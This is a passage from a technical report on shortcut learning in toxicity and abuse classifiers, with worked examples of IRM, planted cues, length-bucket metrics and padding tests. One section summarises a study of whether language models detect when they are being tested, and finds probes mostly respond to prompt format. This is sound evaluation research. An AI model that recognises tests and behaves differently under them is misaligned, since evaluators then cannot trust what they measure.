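In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) planted a different cue in comments from Civil Comments, namely whether a comment was about a particular identity. They ran separate experiments for four identities, labelled Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and NeuroDiverse. In every set, half the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. Of the comments about the identity, 80% were toxic in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% were toxic in the test set. A classifier that used only identity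 would be 85% accurate on data like the training sets and 10% accurate on the test set.

They had two training sets because they wanted to try invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every group of training data. These groups are known as environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the ideal version: among all models whose final classifier is the best possible one for every environment at once, choose the model with the lowest total loss. That is too hard to compute, so in practice developers minimise

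Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (dRₑ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the model's score for a text, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The term in round brackets measures how the loss would change if all the scores were multiplied by a number w slightly above or below 1. If this term is zero in every environment, the scores have the right strength everywhere; otherwise, some feature is more reliable in one environment than in another.

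Suppose a model uses only identity. Ordinary training on both sets together would make it give comments about the identity an 85% chance of being toxic. That is too high for the first environment, where the true share is 80%, and too low for the second, where it is 90%. The derivatives are about +0.087 and −0.087. They are squared so that they don't cancel out, and the squares add up to 0.015. With λ at 1,000, the penalty is about 15, far more than the ordinary loss of 0.85. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments adds no penalty.

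Adragna and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each comment into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained logistic regression on these embeddings with and without the penalty. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Identity | Same pattern, ordinary training | Same pattern, IRM | Reversed pattern, ordinary training | Reversed pattern, IRM |
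|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| NeuroDiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM did better on the reversed pattern for three of the four identities. It still fell well short of the roughly 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a model that ignored identity. That estimate comes from a classifier for comments that mention no identity. They chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the reversed data, so these results may be somewhat inflated.

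A further test supports the view that IRM reduced reliance on identity. When Adragna and colleagues added an explicit identity marker to each embedding, accuracy on the reversed pattern dropped by 8 to 16 points under ordinary training but by only 1.5 to 6 points under IRM. With IRM, errors were also spread more evenly between comments that were about an identity and comments that were not. For the Black identity, the average of the gaps in false positive rate and in the rate of missed toxic comments was 49.6 points with ordinary training and 29.8 with IRM.

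### Did the model settle on comment length?

Adragna and colleagues suspected that if the IRM model was using identity less, it was using comment length instead. They tested this with simpler embeddings built from FastText word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. In one version they added up the vectors of all the words in a comment, and in the other they averaged them. The average is the sum divided by the number of words, so the two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. Both versions included the explicit identity marker.

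| Embedding | Same pattern, ordinary training | Same pattern, IRM | Reversed pattern, ordinary training | Reversed pattern, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed pattern with sums, but only 50.0% with averages, which is no better than chance. Adragna and colleagues infer that averaging removed the feature IRM depended on, and that length is the best candidate.

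Another possible explanation is that training on the averages failed. IRM's accuracy on the reversed pattern was 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.0 over the repeated runs. Exactly half of the test comments were toxic, so the model probably gave every comment the same label in every run. IRM can fail this way because a model that gives every text a score of zero has a penalty of zero, since multiplying the score by w changes nothing. With λ at 1,000, such a model has a total loss of 1.39 over the two environments, compared with about 16 for the model that uses only identity.

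Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, show that this problem is built into the practical version of IRM. In a small example with one reliable and one misleading feature, four models met its conditions exactly. One was the model IRM is meant to find, one always gave a score of zero, and two used the misleading feature. One of those two had a lower training loss than the intended model. They add that enforcing the conditions through a growing penalty makes training unstable and slow.

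The results of ordinary training support the same conclusion. With averages, its scores of 85.1% and 12.0% are close to the 85% and 10% that identity alone would give, so the classifier made almost no use of the words. An average still reflects which words a comment contains, including any insults, but its scale may explain why the classifier made so little use of them. For a comment of 50 words, the average is one fiftieth of the sum, so the model needs weights 50 times as large to get the same effect. The training method penalised the square of each weight, so such large weights would incur a much higher penalty. The identity marker stayed at 0 or 1 in both versions, so the model could use it with little penalty.

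An average of word vectors still contains some information about text length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to predict which of eight length ranges a sentence belonged to from the average of its word vectors. The classifiers were 45% to 65% accurate, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Accuracy fell only slightly when every word was replaced with a random one, so the classifiers were not just recognising words typical of long sentences. Length seems to be detectable mainly because word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out, so an average over more words tends to be smaller in magnitude.

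This last objection is weaker than it looks, because logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and cannot directly calculate the size of a vector. Averaging may therefore well have made length much harder for it to use. Multiplying every averaged vector by the same constant, such as the mean number of words in a comment, would separate the two explanations, because it would restore the scale without restoring the information about length. If IRM still failed, the case for length would be much stronger. Adragna and colleagues did not run this control or report how well length alone predicts toxicity in their three sets, so length remains a plausible explanation but not an established one.

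If they are right, the result exposes a limit of IRM, which penalises features whose relationship to the label varies between environments. Both of their training environments came from the comment sections of online news articles, so an artefact common to the whole collection would have a stable relationship to the label and IRM would not penalise it. Adragna and colleagues warn that a model relying on length would probably do worse on Twitter, which limits post length. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such features "spurious invariant features" and adds a step after IRM to filter them out.

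*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can almost satisfy the penalty and make the ideal predictions on nearly all of the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on test data far enough from the training data. The method also needs to know which environment each text came from, though *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant, ZIN, that infers the environments from other information about the data.

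### Planting a single word

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a balanced sample of Civil Comments, which they call Jigsaw, so that every comment containing the word "people" was toxic. Ramponi and Tonelli's catalogue also lists "people" as a misleading sign of hate. RoBERTa trained on the filtered sample was 86.5% accurate on test data filtered in the same way, but 50.3% accurate on unfiltered comments containing the word. A model that called all of those comments toxic would score about the same if roughly half of them were toxic. RoBERTa trained on unfiltered data was 82.2% accurate on the same comments.

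Chew and colleagues then compared the model's representations of words before and after fine-tuning. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors point in the most similar directions. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "people" included "women", "things" and "person". Afterwards they included "stupidity", "idiots" and "coward". The model had come to represent a neutral word much as it represents an insult, which helps to explain why putting the word in a harmless sentence made so little difference.

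They measured this shift by comparing a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning:

spurious score = (1/K) × Σ |f*(Nᵢ before) − f*(Nᵢ after)|

K is the number of neighbours, Nᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and f* is a reference classifier's probability for one of the two labels, here "toxic". The score for "people" was 28.7 after training on the filtered data and 2.8 after training on unfiltered data.

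Limiting changes to the language model reduced the damage, as expected if the damage comes from those changes. When Chew and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the classification head, accuracy on the unfiltered comments with "people" rose from 50.3% to 70.3%. This agrees with what Baillargeon and Lamontagne found when they trained only the head. Penalising changes to the model's parameters raised accuracy to 80.9%, with a loss of less than two points on the filtered test data. These results are averages over three runs. This approach assumes that the original language model doesn't already have the bias, which is less likely to be true for identity terms than for "people".

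The same method can search for misleading words that nobody planted. Chew and colleagues had no clean reference classifier for this, so they used the classifier trained on the suspect data instead. In the toxicity data, "Canada" scored highest. Its neighbours were other countries before fine-tuning and words such as "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous" afterwards. Human annotators agreed that half of the ten highest-scoring words and 43% of the top fifty had no causal connection to toxicity, so the list needs checking by hand.

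### When two features compete

All of these experiments set a planted feature against the one that the label is supposed to reflect. Which one a model learns depends partly on how easily it can pick up each of them. Researchers have measured this by testing pairs of features, drawn from a set of 37 text features, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. In one test, every training text was either Spanish code or English prose, so language and content predicted the label equally well. When the classifier was then given Spanish prose and English code, it labelled them by language.

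Each feature can be given a single number, its strength, such that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

where D is how strongly the classifier follows feature A rather than B on the test texts, in log-odds, and s is a feature's strength. The idea is the same as a chess rating. Strengths estimated from the other contests picked the right winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models. For probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%.

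There is a simple reason why this should work for probes. Suppose that feature A shifts the activations by a vector a in one direction or the other, and feature B by a vector b. The training texts then sit around a + b and −a − b, and the simplest probe measures position along the line between them. A test text with the features in conflict sits at a − b, and its score is

(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

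The probe relies on whichever feature has the larger effect on the activations, even if the developer intended it to use the other. Fine-tuned models are less predictable because fine-tuning changes the activations.

Language and "leetspeak", in which numerals replace letters, were among the strongest features. Harmful advice and lying were among the weakest, although harmfulness was stronger when a model with 27 billion parameters was fine-tuned. This suggests that a classifier meant to detect harmful text may learn style instead if the harmful and harmless examples also differ in style. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely more on it but hardly affected probes. Adding counterexamples helped both, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

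Length was not one of the 37 features, and differences in length between the training texts predicted the winner only 53% of the time, close to chance. The feature contests used texts written by a language model, and an AI system carried out most of the work. The person in charge thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### Format and purpose

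Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied the same logic to the claim that language models can recognise when someone is testing them. Several studies had based this claim on the success of probes trained to tell test questions from ordinary requests. But test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

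Devbunova collected text for all four combinations of purpose (test item or real user request) and style (benchmark or conversational). She took benchmark questions and real user requests, then had a language model rewrite requests as benchmark-style questions. For conversational test items, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests only 113, so to control for length she sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of requests from each.

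| Training of the probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The figures are the share of prompts that the probe classified as tests. The probe trained in the usual way almost always classified prompts by their format. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. The two training groups were matched for length, so length could not explain how the probe distinguished them.

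The second row is weaker evidence, even though it looks like a complete repair. Devbunova tested this probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups it was trained on. All the conversational test items came from MuTual, and one language model wrote all the rewritten requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise those two sources without learning anything about the purpose of a prompt. She also matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the original requests, and the conversational items were shorter. The study used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and she does not claim that models cannot recognise tests.

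### From planted features to natural data

Adding a misleading feature lets the experimenter control the cause, which isn't possible in an audit. RoBERTa collapsed on reversed lengths when trained on filtered reviews but not when trained on unfiltered ones, so the filtering caused the collapse. Standard classifiers can neglect good evidence in the words when an irrelevant feature predicts the label better.

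It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary abuse data, because experimenters usually make the planted correlation very strong. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments about the Black identity are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so the odds of toxicity are about three times as high. In the training sets of Adragna and colleagues, the odds were 16 times as high for comments about an identity in one environment and 81 times as high in the other. Chew and colleagues made the word "people" a perfect predictor of toxicity. In a smaller test with product reviews, they weakened the link between planted words and labels to 90% and 80%. The planted words still moved towards the vocabulary of their label, but less far.

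Filtering also changes more than the chosen feature. A long negative review probably contains more detail and more topics than a short one, so a model that fails on reversed lengths may have learned something correlated with length rather than length itself. Testing the same review with and without neutral padding would better isolate length. Similarly, removing every harmless comment that contains "people" removes some harmless discussion of politics and society.

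None of these experiments planted a length difference in abuse data. A useful one would start with comments of both labels at every length and raise the odds ratio between short and long comments in steps, perhaps from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, while keeping the overall base rate and training set size fixed. It would repeat each training run several times and measure recall and false positive rate separately for short and long comments. The results would show how the errors caused by the correlation vary with its strength, and developers who knew the odds ratio in their own data could use them to estimate the effect on their classifier.

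## Scoring a classifier separately by text length

Anyone with labelled test texts and a classifier's scores can evaluate short and long texts separately, whereas few developers can rebuild their training data with a planted length difference. Separate evaluation can reveal errors that don't show up in an overall figure. But a gap between short and long texts doesn't prove that the classifier uses length. To check that, a developer needs to change the length of the same texts and test the classifier again.

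### Choosing the buckets and the threshold

A length bucket is the group of texts whose length falls in a given range. Developers should fix the ranges before looking at any results, because someone who tries enough cut points will find a gap in scores between buckets by chance. They can place cuts where something changes in practice, such as at a platform's character limit or the point where the classifier truncates its input, or they can choose cuts that put about the same number of texts in each bucket. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) separated comments of under 100 characters from the full set. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that looks for security flaws in source code, divided functions into five ranges, with cuts at 79, 160, 300 and 660 tokens,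 so that each held about a fifth of the training data.

Even buckets of equal size can contain very few of the texts that matter. In that study, only 8 of the 564 test pairs fell in the shortest range, so Bian and colleagues had to merge it with the next one. Each bucket's results should therefore come with its base rate and its counts of toxic and harmless texts.

The ranges should also be the same for toxic and harmless texts. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a detector of harmful answers from language models, sorts harmful and safe answers by length separately and divides each group into fifths. This guarantees enough texts in every bucket, but the longest fifth of the harmful answers may cover a different range from the longest fifth of the safe ones, in which case recall in one can't be compared with the false positive rate in the other. The method still revealed that most of the false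 positives on one of the test collections fell in the longest fifth of the safe answers, a pattern that wasn't visible in the overall rate.

Next, the developer applies one threshold to every bucket, preferably the one the platform uses. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the false positive rate on their general test set equalled the share of toxic comments missed. Setting a separate threshold for each bucket would conceal the differences the check is meant to find. When Bian and colleagues used one threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate overall, 76% of their detector's alarms came from the longest fifth of functions, compared with 24% when they used a separate threshold for each length range.

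### The invented example by bucket

Suppose that a developer scores a classifier on the invented dataset of 10,000 comments and gets these results.

| | Short comments | Long comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 17.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Toxic comments flagged | 630 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 780 of 1,000 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 330 of 3,300 | 57 of 5,700 | 387 of 9,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 78% |
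| False positive rate | 10% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| Precision | 66% | 72% | 67% |

The classifier's recall is 78% overall, but it catches nine in ten of the short toxic comments and only half of the long ones. It is also ten times as likely to flag a harmless comment if the comment is short. Accuracy and precision would give the opposite impression of its recall, because both are higher for long comments. So few long comments are toxic that missing half of them barely lowers accuracy.

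The overall figure also depends on the mix of lengths. If q is the share of toxic comments that are short, then

overall recall = q × 90% + (1 − q) × 50%

In the original data q is 0.7 and recall is 78%. On a platform where 70% of toxic comments are long, q is 0.3 and recall falls to 62%, although the classifier is unchanged. If 63.3% of the harmless comments there are short, the overall false positive rate rises from 4.3% to 6.7%. These forecasts assume that the rates within each length bucket stay the same on the new platform. That is optimistic, because its comments will differ in more than length.

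The last step is to read the bias-conflicting examples that the classifier got wrong, which here are the 330 short harmless comments it flagged and the 150 long toxic ones it missed. Bias-conflicting examples make up 36% of the dataset but 79% of the errors (480 of 607). Reading them alongside correctly classified comments from the same bucket may reveal a simpler cause, such as wrong labels, swearing without abuse, or insults past the point where the classifier cuts off the text.

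### Balancing identity terms by length

Dixon and colleagues grouped comments by length to repair a dataset. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. For several such terms, Dixon and colleagues plotted the percentage of toxic comments at each length, which varied with both length and term.

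They then added harmless texts containing the terms with the greatest imbalance. For each term and length bucket, they added enough to bring the share of toxic comments into line with the dataset as a whole. If a bucket has T toxic and H harmless comments with a term, and the target share is p, the number to add is

T × (1 − p)/p − H

Suppose a term occurs in 30 toxic and 20 harmless short comments, and in 5 toxic and 45 harmless long ones, and the target is for 10% of the comments with the term to be toxic at each length. Reaching it takes 250 more harmless short comments and no more long ones. Ignoring length would give the same total of 250. But if all the added comments were long, 60% of the short comments with the term would still be toxic, and a classifier could still learn that a short comment with the term is probably toxic.

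The 4,620 added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed to be harmless. They had 1,000 checked, and 99.5% were harmless. To find out whether extra data alone would help, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. They trained each model ten times and tested it on 31,866 ordinary comments and on 77,000 sentences made by filling templates with different identity terms. Half of the template sentences were toxic.

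| Model | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive differences | False negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Random articles added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Balanced articles added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The last two columns measure how unevenly errors fall across identity terms. Dixon and colleagues compared the error rate on sentences with each term to the error rate on all the template sentences, then added up the absolute differences. Each difference is at most 1, and there were only about 50 terms, so a total of 74.13 presumably also adds up the ten training runs. If so, the average difference in false positive rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

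Balancing therefore helped with identity terms with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, and adding random article texts didn't. Both sets of additions came from articles, so the change of source can't explain the difference in results.

The experiment gives much less support to another claim in the paper, that balancing by length was "especially important". Testing this would require an ablation in which a model gets the same number of harmless texts with the same identity terms, but chosen without regard to length. The random control omits the choice of terms as well as the choice of lengths, so the gain could come entirely from the terms. Dixon and colleagues also report no scores by length, and nearly all the template sentences are short. They say the models were "sensitive to length" but publish no measurement of this.

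### Comparing scores across buckets

Many people use toxicity scores to sort comments, so they have no threshold. They can use AUC instead of recall and false positive rates, but calculating AUC separately for each length bucket may not reveal a shift in scores between buckets. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, a model had an AUC of 0.93 within each of three groups but only 0.79 on the groups combined, because it scored everything in one group too high.

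Their first remedy was pinned AUC, which is calculated on a group mixed with an equally large sample of the whole dataset. The same team later found it unreliable when base rates differ between groups, as they often do between length buckets. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed three AUCs that compare a subgroup with the rest of the data, called the background. They designed these metrics for comments about particular identities, but the subgroup can also be a length bucket. In the table, short comments are the subgroup and long ones are the background.

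| Measure | Toxic comments used | Harmless comments used | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | short | short | 0.97 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | long | short | 0.82 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | short | long | 0.99 |

"Positive" means toxic. The values assume that the scores of the four groups (short toxic, short harmless, long toxic and long harmless) follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to match the recall and false positive rates above. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless texts in the bucket often score higher than toxic texts outside it, which leads to false positives. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic texts in the bucket often score lower than harmless texts outside it, so the classifier will probably miss them. With only two buckets, the BPSN AUC for short comments is the AUC on the bias-conflicting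 examples.

Under the same assumption, the AUC among long comments is 0.95, so the classifier ranks comments well within both buckets. Its overall AUC is 0.96, the same as for Dixon and colleagues' original model. The problem does not show in the overall AUC because only 11% of toxic-harmless pairs combine a long toxic comment with a short harmless one.

Borkan and colleagues also define the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label:

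gap = 1/2 − P(a background text scores higher than a subgroup text)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. For short comments in the example, it is 0.32 among toxic comments and 0.27 among harmless ones, so short comments tend to score higher whatever their label. The gap can reveal a shift in scores too small to rank any harmless text above a toxic one. In one of their simulations, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 while the gap was 0.42.

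Texts within a wide length bucket still vary in length, so a classifier can still raise its AUC there by using length. Comparing texts of more similar length reduces this effect. In the source-code study, a rule that used only length had an AUC of 0.813, close to the 0.836 of CodeBERT, a language model fine-tuned for the task. Bian and colleagues then compared only flawed and sound functions whose lengths differed by no more than about 5%. The length rule's AUC fell to 0.502, about chance, and CodeBERT's fell to 0.670.

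### What happened on short comments

Borkan and colleagues applied their measures to two public models from Perspective API. TOXICITY@1 was the first version, and TOXICITY@6, the latest at the time, used the balancing method of Dixon and colleagues. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The value of 0.43 is worse than chance, so a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. Yet the subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was already 0.98, so the old model separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word but scored both too high.

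These short sentences are artificial. For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had people label 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. Of the comments that mention homosexuality, 28.4% were toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. The AUCs were lower and varied more on the forum comments than on the templates.

TOXICITY@1 was more biased on comments under 100 characters than on the full set, with lower subgroup and BPSN AUCs. For short comments about gay or lesbian people, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely. TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 on short comments for most identities and measures, but results on the full set changed much less. Borkan and colleagues suspect that the fix did not carry over to longer comments.

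This is indirect evidence that the length of the added texts matters, since most of them were short and most of the improvement was on short comments. Results did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless texts, which makes it more likely that the added data caused the gains elsewhere. But short comments also had more bias to remove, and no version had the same additions without the length balancing. The study divides comments by identity within each length category but never treats short comments as a subgroup, so it doesn't settle whether Perspective gives short comments higher scores in general.

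Perspective closes at the end of the year, so there is little time left to test it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to use the API to reproduce the scores behind the papers that Hartmann and colleagues counted. Even while the service runs, old results may not hold for the current models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection used to test language models, and found that about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 changed the other way. Scores for each length bucket from a service like this therefore need a date and a model version.

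### Other reasons for a gap

Different base rates can make a classifier's precision differ between the two buckets even when its recall and false positive rate are the same in both. Suppose that recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5% on both short and long comments. In the invented dataset, precision is then 77% on short comments and 46% on long ones, because a much smaller share of the long comments are toxic. The comparison should therefore use recall and the false positive rate, which do not depend on the base rate in this way.

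Texts of some lengths may also be harder to classify. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a study of software for detecting machine-written text, found that the texts the software misclassified were on average shorter, for both kinds of error. Machine-written texts that it missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught. Human-written texts that it flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it passed. The study attributes this to short texts containing too little evidence.

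Difficulty of this kind usually lowers a bucket's recall and raises its false positive rate. A shortcut that links shortness to toxicity raises both among short texts, as in the invented example. The AUCs also differ between the two patterns. When Borkan and colleagues simulated a large upward shift in a subgroup's scores, its subgroup AUC stayed at 1.0 and its BPSN AUC fell to 0.76. For a simulated subgroup that was hard to classify, the subgroup AUC fell to 0.93 and the other two AUCs stayed at 0.99.

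Random variation can produce a gap too, even if a detector has learned nothing about length from its training labels. Many detectors in effect average evidence over a text, and averages over fewer words vary more. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), also about machine-written text, warns that a threshold set for 1% false positives on passages of 200 tokens can give a very different rate on passages of 20. In an idealised case where a score is the average of independent values for each token, its spread is √10, or about 3.2, times as wide at 20 tokens as at 200. The 1% threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for long passages but 0.74 above it for short ones, so the false positive rate rises to 23%.

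Long texts cause other mechanical problems. The detector in *TRACE* checks an answer repeatedly as a language model generates it, so a longer answer has more chances to cross the threshold. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scored the same documents with Perspective whole, in pieces of 2,000 characters and in pieces of 5,000, averaging the scores of the pieces, and got different results. The 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues report would help to explain the differences, since Perspective would score another passage with each new piece.

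Labelling errors can matter as much as classifier errors. Suppose that 100 of the 300 long comments labelled toxic are harmless, perhaps because annotators skimmed them and reacted to a quoted insult. A classifier that flags 75% of the 200 truly toxic comments and 1% of the mislabelled ones will flag 151 of the 300. Its measured recall is about 50%, although its true recall is 75%.

Finally, short and long comments differ in content. Short harmless comments may be blunter or more profane, and long toxic ones may rely more on sarcasm or insinuation. A classifier that responded to swearing and ignored length could then produce the same results as the invented example, including the shift in scores. Finer length buckets would not help, because comments of different lengths would still differ in content.

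### Changing the length of the same text

To separate length from content, a tester has to change the length of a text while keeping its meaning and its label. For a toxicity classifier, one way is to add neutral sentences to short toxic comments until they are as long as the comments in the long bucket. If r is the recall on the padded comments, the gap in recall divides into two parts:

90% − 50% = (90% − r) + (r − 50%)

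The first part is the effect of lengthening the same comments, and the second comes from other differences between short and long comments. Lengthening accounts for 10 of the 40 points if r is 80%, and for 35 if r is 55%. Padding the short harmless comments splits the gap in false positive rates in the same way. People should check a sample of the padded comments, because a paragraph of calm prose might make an insult seem milder and change the correct label.

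Bian and colleagues ran a test of this kind on source code, using pairs of functions in which one had a security flaw and the other was the repaired version. A good detector should give the flawed version the higher score. But repairs usually add code, and in the training data only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions had flaws, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. A detector that relied on length would therefore tend to give the repaired version the higher score.

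When a repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT scored the flawed version higher in only 25.8% of pairs. Bian and colleagues note that this result can't identify the cause, because a larger repair changes both length and content. So they took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and padded the flawed version with unrelated code comments, which don't affect how the code runs. The table shows how often each detector scored the flawed version higher.

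| Detector | Original pair | Filler added to both versions | Flawed version padded to equal length | Flawed version padded until longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 20% | 83% | 91% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 33% | 49% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 30% | 56% | 70% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 23% | 77% | 89% |

Making the flawed version longer reversed the usual ranking for all four detectors. Adding the same filler to both versions changed the results much less, so the extra comments themselves were not the main cause. At equal lengths, CodeBERT and CodeT5 usually ranked the flawed version higher, while UniXcoder was close to chance. CodeBERT and CodeT5 had therefore learned something about the flaws, but length had been overriding it.

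The results depended heavily on the filler. At equal length, CodeBERT scored the flawed version higher in 83% of pairs with real comments, compared with 28% for comments made only of hyphens. Hyphens hardly affected GraphCodeBERT's scores. Every filler changes something besides length, so a tester should try several kinds and include a control that adds the same filler to both texts. For toxicity classifiers, it would also make sense to vary the filler's position, since padding before an insult can push the insult past the point where the classifier truncates the text.

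Even a clear effect of padding does not show that the training data made a classifier sensitive to length. A model that averages evidence over words would give a padded insult a lower score regardless of how its developers collected the data. To trace the effect to the dataset, the developers would have to retrain the model on data with the same base rate of toxicity at every length and see whether the effect shrinks.

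### Negative emotion as a shortcut

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, asked a similar question about negative emotion. Words such as "disgusting" are a reasonable sign of abuse, but people also use them to condemn abuse or describe their own mistreatment. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid the term "spurious correlation" because negative emotion is relevant to the label. They test whether a classifier wrongly treats it as sufficient for abuse regardless of context.

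Their approach keeps the feature constant and varies the label, the reverse of padding. They used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Of these, 140 are hateful and describe a protected group in very negative terms, and the other 140 are harmless and object to such descriptions. They tested three classifiers based on RoBERTa and named after their training data. For each classifier, they calculated accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the area under the accuracy curve from 1.

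For a test set with equal numbers of each label, the result simplifies to

false sufficiency = 1/2 − (mean score of abusive texts − mean score of harmless texts)/2

A classifier gets 0.50 if it gives both groups the same scores, and zero if it gives every hateful sentence 1 and every harmless one 0. The results were 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. This means that hateful sentences scored on average about 0.20 higher than harmless ones under Jigsaw, 0.18 higher under Civil Comments and no higher under TweetEval. The measure depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence 0.9 and every harmless one 0.8 would rank them perfectly and still get 0.45.

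The classifiers differed more in a test set about groups such as teachers and football players. For sentences with words of disgust, false sufficiency was 0.08 for Jigsaw, 0.13 for Civil Comments and 0.36 for TweetEval. For anger, it was 0.28, 0.35 and 0.36. How much a classifier relied on emotion therefore depended on both the classifier and the emotion.

The same design could test for reliance on length, using only short comments, half of them toxic. It would catch a classifier that labels nearly all short comments toxic, but it could miss one that relies on length less heavily. In the invented example, the classifier separates short toxic comments from short harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.97, even though it flags short harmless comments ten times as often as long harmless ones.

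Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled test set. They trained a probe to distinguish random tweets from sentences that describe protected groups with words of anger or disgust, which gave them a direction for negative emotion in the language model's internal representations. They then calculated how much a small move in that direction would raise the abuse score of ordinary tweets. The average increase was 0.15 for TweetEval, against 0.01 for directions derived from random tweets. For Civil Comments it was 0.05 against 0.00. For Jigsaw it was no larger than for the random directions (0.04 against 0.05). The method assumes that a straight line can represent the concept, and Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing classifiers.

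## Tests on datasets the classifier was not trained on

Testing a classifier on a different dataset can show that it relies on quirks of its training data even if nobody suspects a particular one, whereas length buckets and padding only help if someone already suspects length. The new texts come from different sites, search terms and annotators, so a classifier that has learned such quirks will probably make more mistakes on them.

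Leave-one-dataset-out testing does this systematically. A developer with several datasets sets one aside, trains a classifier on all the others and scores it on the one set aside, then repeats the process for each dataset:

score for dataset i = performance on Dᵢ of the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

The usual comparison is with cross-validation, in which the developer pools the datasets, divides the texts at random into (say) five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Suppose that the harmless comments in one dataset tend to end with a signature that nobody has noticed. Learning the signature improves a classifier's score in cross-validation. If the developer instead leaves that dataset out of training and tests on it, the classifier has to rely on what it learned from the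 other datasets.

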